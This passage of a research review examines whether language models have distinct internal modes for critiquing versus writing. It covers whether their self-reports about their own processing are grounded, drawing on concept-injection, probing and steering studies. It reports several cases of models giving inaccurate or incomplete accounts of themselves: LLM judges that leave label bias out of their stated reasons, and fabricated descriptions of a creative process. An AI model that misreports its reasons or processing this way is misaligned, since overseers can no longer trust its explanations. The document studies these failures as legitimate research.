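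In these models, later tokens can't affect the states of earlier ones, so if the transcript came before the question, its states were the same for all ten questions, apart from tiny rounding differences. Any other differences must have arisen as the model processed the question and wrote its reply. The suggestion can therefore be correct only if the transcript's states contained no overall assessment, or if they did but the model didn't use that assessment in its reply.

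For simple judgments, the evidence is against the strong version of the claim that roles and tasks change a model's internal processing. Jang and colleagues could predict whether an answer was correct before the model was asked to judge it, and much of the later judgment stayed the same when the phrasing changed. Small models' internal states also contain information about a text's quality that their replies don't convey. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the states of models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters to predict the scores a much larger model gave solutions to math and science problems. The classifiers predicted these scores much better than the small models did when asked for a score, but they had the advantage of training on examples of the larger model's scores.

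A broad rating of a person or an essay may be different because it combines many qualities, such as originality, accuracy and style, and no single weighting of them is correct. A model might represent each quality consistently and still give a different total when the request suggests a different weighting. Corbinuw would then be right that the model constructs its overall score on request, but not if that means constructing it from nothing. A different weighting would not excuse Grok's false statement that the person lacked interest in technical details.

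Nobody has tested this explanation on broad ratings. Researchers could train probes for several qualities, check that each probe's readings agree across requests, and measure how much each quality contributes to the final score under each request.

### The missing comparison of critique and generation

None of these studies directly compares a model's internal processing when it criticizes a text with its processing when it writes one. Li and colleagues come closest with their hypothesis that evaluation needs less capacity than generation, but this concerns how powerful a model has to be for each task, not whether the tasks put the same model into different states.

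Most of the models whose activations these researchers recorded have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and all the named ones are open-weight. Outside researchers can't normally record the activations of leading closed models such as Claude or GPT, so it is unknown whether the same patterns appear in those models. Their developers could run the same tests.

A direct comparison would start with flawed and sound versions of many texts. Separate requests would ask the model to list each text's errors, summarize it, praise it or continue it. Each request would have several wordings, some asking for a warm or a harsh tone. The request would come after the text, so the model's internal states for the text would be the same whichever request followed.

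Researchers would train a probe to distinguish requests for criticism from other requests, then test it on new texts, new wordings and both tones. The test would also include prompts that mention criticism without requesting it, such as a request to translate the sentence "list the errors". If the probe classified that prompt as a request for criticism, it would be detecting particular words rather than a distinct mode of processing.

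Steering the model along the direction the probe found would be the decisive test. If the direction represents a critique mode, subtracting it while the model lists errors should lower d', which measures how well the model tells flawed texts from sound ones, without making its writing less fluent. Adding it when the model is asked for general comments should raise d'. If steering changed only the number of objections or their tone, the direction would represent a readiness to object or a style of writing. Because the direction might simply disrupt the model, researchers should compare it with random directions of the same length and with a direction for harsh tone. They should also check whether it affects the quality of a story continuation, since a direction that improved criticism and storytelling equally would not be specific to critique.

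## Can a model's own account of how it critiques or creates be trusted?

Most users can't record a model's activations, but they can ask the model how it processed a text. Models often reply that criticizing a text feels different from writing one, or that a certain prompt changed how they processed the text. These replies are self-reports, meaning statements a model makes about its own internal processing.

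A typical example comes from *Claude's Epistemic Behavior Changes When It's Made Aware of Its Own Experience*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing. The author asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which happened after the model's training data ended. Claude didn't search the web and wrongly replied that Maduro was still in power. In a new conversation, the author first asked it to notice what was there before it began constructing an answer, and Claude described a kind of presence. When the author asked about Maduro again, Claude searched the web and answered correctly.

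Claude later explained that gaps in its knowledge stand out in a "noticing mode", whereas it normally fills them with something plausible. The search was observed, but the noticing mode is only Claude's explanation of it. The explanation also repeats imagery from the author's prompts, such as a stillness between words, so Claude could have written it without access to its activations.

Even the change in behavior is uncertain, and the author calls the result "basically n=1". If Claude searched half the time regardless of what the user wrote first, it would fail to search and then search in a quarter of such pairs. The author also acknowledges that the prompt may have worked as an indirect request to be careful.

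### Four criteria for a self-report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, sets four criteria for a self-report that shows introspective awareness.

The first is accuracy, meaning the description must be true. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, and in the last it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times while revising. The model couldn't read aloud, and this version didn't draft its replies before giving them.

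A model's description of its own state is grounded if a different state would lead to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may have learned the phrase in training without inspecting its architecture.

Internality means that this influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it answered correctly, citing the consistency of its recent responses. They count this as a minimal form of introspection, but it fails Lindsey's criterion because anyone reading the responses could have made the same guess. A model that has just written a harsh review could likewise infer from the review that it was in a "critical mode".

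The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent the fact that it is in a state, not just put that state into words. If researchers alter a model's activations to make the word "love" more likely and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that is now the most likely next word. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that a model meets this criterion.

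### What models leave out when they explain a verdict

Models often fail to mention what influenced their criticism. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), LLM judges favored responses labeled as new (2025) over those labeled as old (1950), and responses labeled as human-written over those labeled as AI-written, but didn't mention the labels in their written reasons.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures how often verdicts change when the labels are swapped and how often explanations acknowledge the label. But its judges were asked only for a concise justification of each verdict, so an explanation that omits the label is incomplete rather than a false denial.

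A small independent experiment, *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), asked models directly about influences on their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal, after reading a sentence with a figure about three times too high or too low. The study predicted that the models would name this sentence as an influence more often if they listed influences before estimating than after. The paper's introduction still presents this prediction as a finding, but the results contradict it.

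The wording of the question mattered far more than its timing. When the prompt asked what "could bias" the estimate, the models named the sentence 100% of the time before answering and 99% after. When it asked what had actually changed the estimate, they named it 9% of the time before and 5% after. Almost any reader of the prompt could answer the first question correctly, so the answer reveals little about the model.

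When asked the second question, the models named the false figure in about 10 of the 24 trials in which their estimate had moved at least 15% toward it, and in about 15 of the other 336. These counts give a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.95, so the models named the figure more reliably when it had influenced them but still missed most of the real influences. In seven of the eight combinations of model and problem where the figure clearly moved the estimate, the model's typical estimate was the false figure itself. In those cases, the model could have recognized the influence by comparing the prompt with its answer, which would fail the internality criterion.

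Removing a remark such as "I wrote this" and rerunning the prompt several times is a better test of whether the remark affected a critique than asking the model.

### Concept injection

Researchers usually can't check a model's self-report because they don't know what a correct one would be. Concept injection avoids this problem by creating a known internal state. Lindsey used steering to add the pattern for a word such as "bread" to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

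Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, did best. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, before writing the word. None of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials without an injection, though their actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some experimental versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, had high false alarm rates.

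A correct report from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of a correct report was only weak evidence that there was no injection. If half of all trials contained an injection, about 44% of the trials without a correct report would still contain an injection.

Opus 4.1 did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When Lindsey asked it whether it was experiencing anything unusual, a question closer to the LessWrong prompt, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept.

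Lindsey also tested whether models could control their internal representation of a word. The models copied a sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". On average, their activations matched the word's pattern more closely with "think" than with "don't think", although the pattern often stayed above its usual level even then. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer and so had almost no effect on the output.

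An instruction to enter a critical mode may therefore change a model's activations so that they represent the idea of criticism more strongly, without making the model check the text more carefully.

### What do the models detect?

A model may detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". At one setting, injections also led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

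Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition to the ordinary test of whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations. In this condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the ordinary test with few false alarms, yet they often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when given a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. Their success on the ordinary test may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

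Some of the reports models give about themselves have a traceable internal cause. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three small models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% by chance, but the team had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials.

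The team found two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. "Gate" heads influenced whether the model reported any change, and "router" heads influenced which position it named. Replacing the gate heads' output with values from a run without an injection made the model report fewer positions, even when the router heads still supplied the location.

However, the position of an injection may be unusually easy to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences. Early in the model's training, a simple probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). The fully trained base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Even before any training, when the network's weights were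 random, the probe reached 37.2%. An injection leaves such an obvious trace that a model could learn to report it without a general ability to inspect its own processing.

### Telling grounded reports from ungrounded ones

A model's self-report can be accurate without being based on the internal state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports usually matched the natural values well. But when the team replaced a value with another, reports about later layers often did not reflect the change. The models had learned to predict the value from related signals, a shortcut the team calls "causal bypass".

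Including replaced values in the training fixed most of the problem and made reports on unfamiliar kinds of text more accurate. Tang and colleagues consider a report faithful only if it follows both natural and replaced values. A model whose reports followed only replaced values might just be detecting an anomaly.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence that a model's self-reports are grounded, without reading the reports. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters with random hidden preferences, such as how much a washing machine's noise mattered compared with its price. They never asked the model to describe these preferences during training.

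Partway through training, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions only weakly matched its choices (0.25). After more training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore become good at a task before it can accurately describe how it does it.

The team then trained 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one in each pair giving accurate descriptions and the other inaccurate ones. For each model, they measured which of its newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. The two measurements had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. A similar test could compare the parts a model uses to find flaws with those it uses to explain how it finds them, but nobody has published one.

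A user could ask a model to rate how critical it feels on a scale from 0 to 9, which might seem easier to check than a description. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using probes to track each state before and after the question.

The question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Where ratings and readings had a clear positive association, readings taken before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while readings taken after it explained 13.6%.

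The ratings partly depended on the states they described, since steering a state changed its rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating was more closely associated with its own state than with any of the other three in only nine of the 32. A high rating for feeling critical might therefore reflect a different state, or a change that the question caused.

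### From an injected concept to a critique mode

Some of the strongest evidence that a model's reports can be grounded in its internal states comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The company found a small set of activation patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that the model can report and use in reasoning. In one test, Claude silently picked a sport. When researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

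These patterns also appear in criticism and creative writing. "ERROR" appeared when Claude read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, its planned rhyme word appeared at the start of the line, and replacing that word changed the whole line. A report such as "I had already chosen the rhyme" could therefore be accurate and grounded.

The internal state a model can report isn't always the one that controls its writing. When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, a model's account of its critique might reflect a real internal "criticism" pattern while other processing finds the flaws.

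Vivid descriptions of a mode aren't good evidence either. When researchers removed the patterns, Claude described both its own experience and other people's in flatter, more mechanical language. The patterns seem to support vivid descriptions of experience in general, not just Claude's descriptions of itself.

Detecting an injected concept is also much simpler than describing a critique mode. Researchers know which concept they injected, so they can check the model's answer, but they have no confirmed critique mode to compare with a model's description. Even the critique vector came from prompts that asked for solutions, not criticism. A mode would also have to last through a long reply, while an injected concept is a single pattern. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that even models trained to predict their own behavior struggled when the prediction required reasoning about a long output, such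 as a story.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that leading models have information about their own behavior that an outside observer lacks. But models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on others, so success at naming a concept or predicting an answer doesn't show that a model can explain how it criticizes a text.

### A test of a claimed critique mode

Suppose a model claims that being asked for criticism puts it in a mode where it notices gaps it would otherwise miss. Before collecting any data, researchers could predict from this claim that d' (how well the model tells flawed texts from sound ones) should rise when the mode is active.

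They would then use a probe to find the direction for requests for criticism, as in the proposed comparison of critique and generation. In each trial of the main experiment, the model would read a new text under one of five conditions, chosen at random:

- Software strengthens the direction.
- Software weakens the direction.
- Software adds a random direction of the same length.
- The prompt says that the model is obsessed with finding faults, but its activations are left alone.
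- Nothing changes.

The people scoring the model's replies would see only the replies, so they would not know which condition applied. Only the fourth condition would be visible in the model's prompt.

Each trial would use two copies of the model. One would write the critique, and the other would report, before writing anything else, whether it was in the claimed mode. The question then couldn't affect the critique, and the model couldn't base its report on the critique. The reporting copy would answer with a letter whose meaning changed between trials, because steering might otherwise just make the word "critical" more likely. A separate model would guess the answer from the prompt alone, to show how much anyone could infer from the text.

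The reports would count as following the state only if they changed when researchers strengthened or weakened the direction, and tracked its natural strength when researchers left it alone. The random direction and the prompt about faults should not have the same effect.

| Reports follow the state? | d' changes as predicted? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model's claim has good support |
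| Yes | No | The model can report the state, but the state doesn't improve its criticism |
| No | Yes | The state improves criticism, but the model can't report it |
| No | No | The claim is wrong, or the researchers found the wrong direction |

If the model reported the mode in 20% of trials with the direction strengthened and 5% with a random direction, about 75 trials of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a modest change in d' would take many more trials, as it would with a harsh role.

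Users of closed models can't change activations, but they can test whether a prompt changes the model's behavior at all. To test the LessWrong awareness prompt, they could ask 50 questions about recent events and 50 that need no search, each in a new conversation. They would repeat the questions with an unrelated prompt of equal length and with a plain reminder to check for recent news. If the reminder worked as well as the awareness prompt, the result would give no reason to believe the model has a noticing mode.
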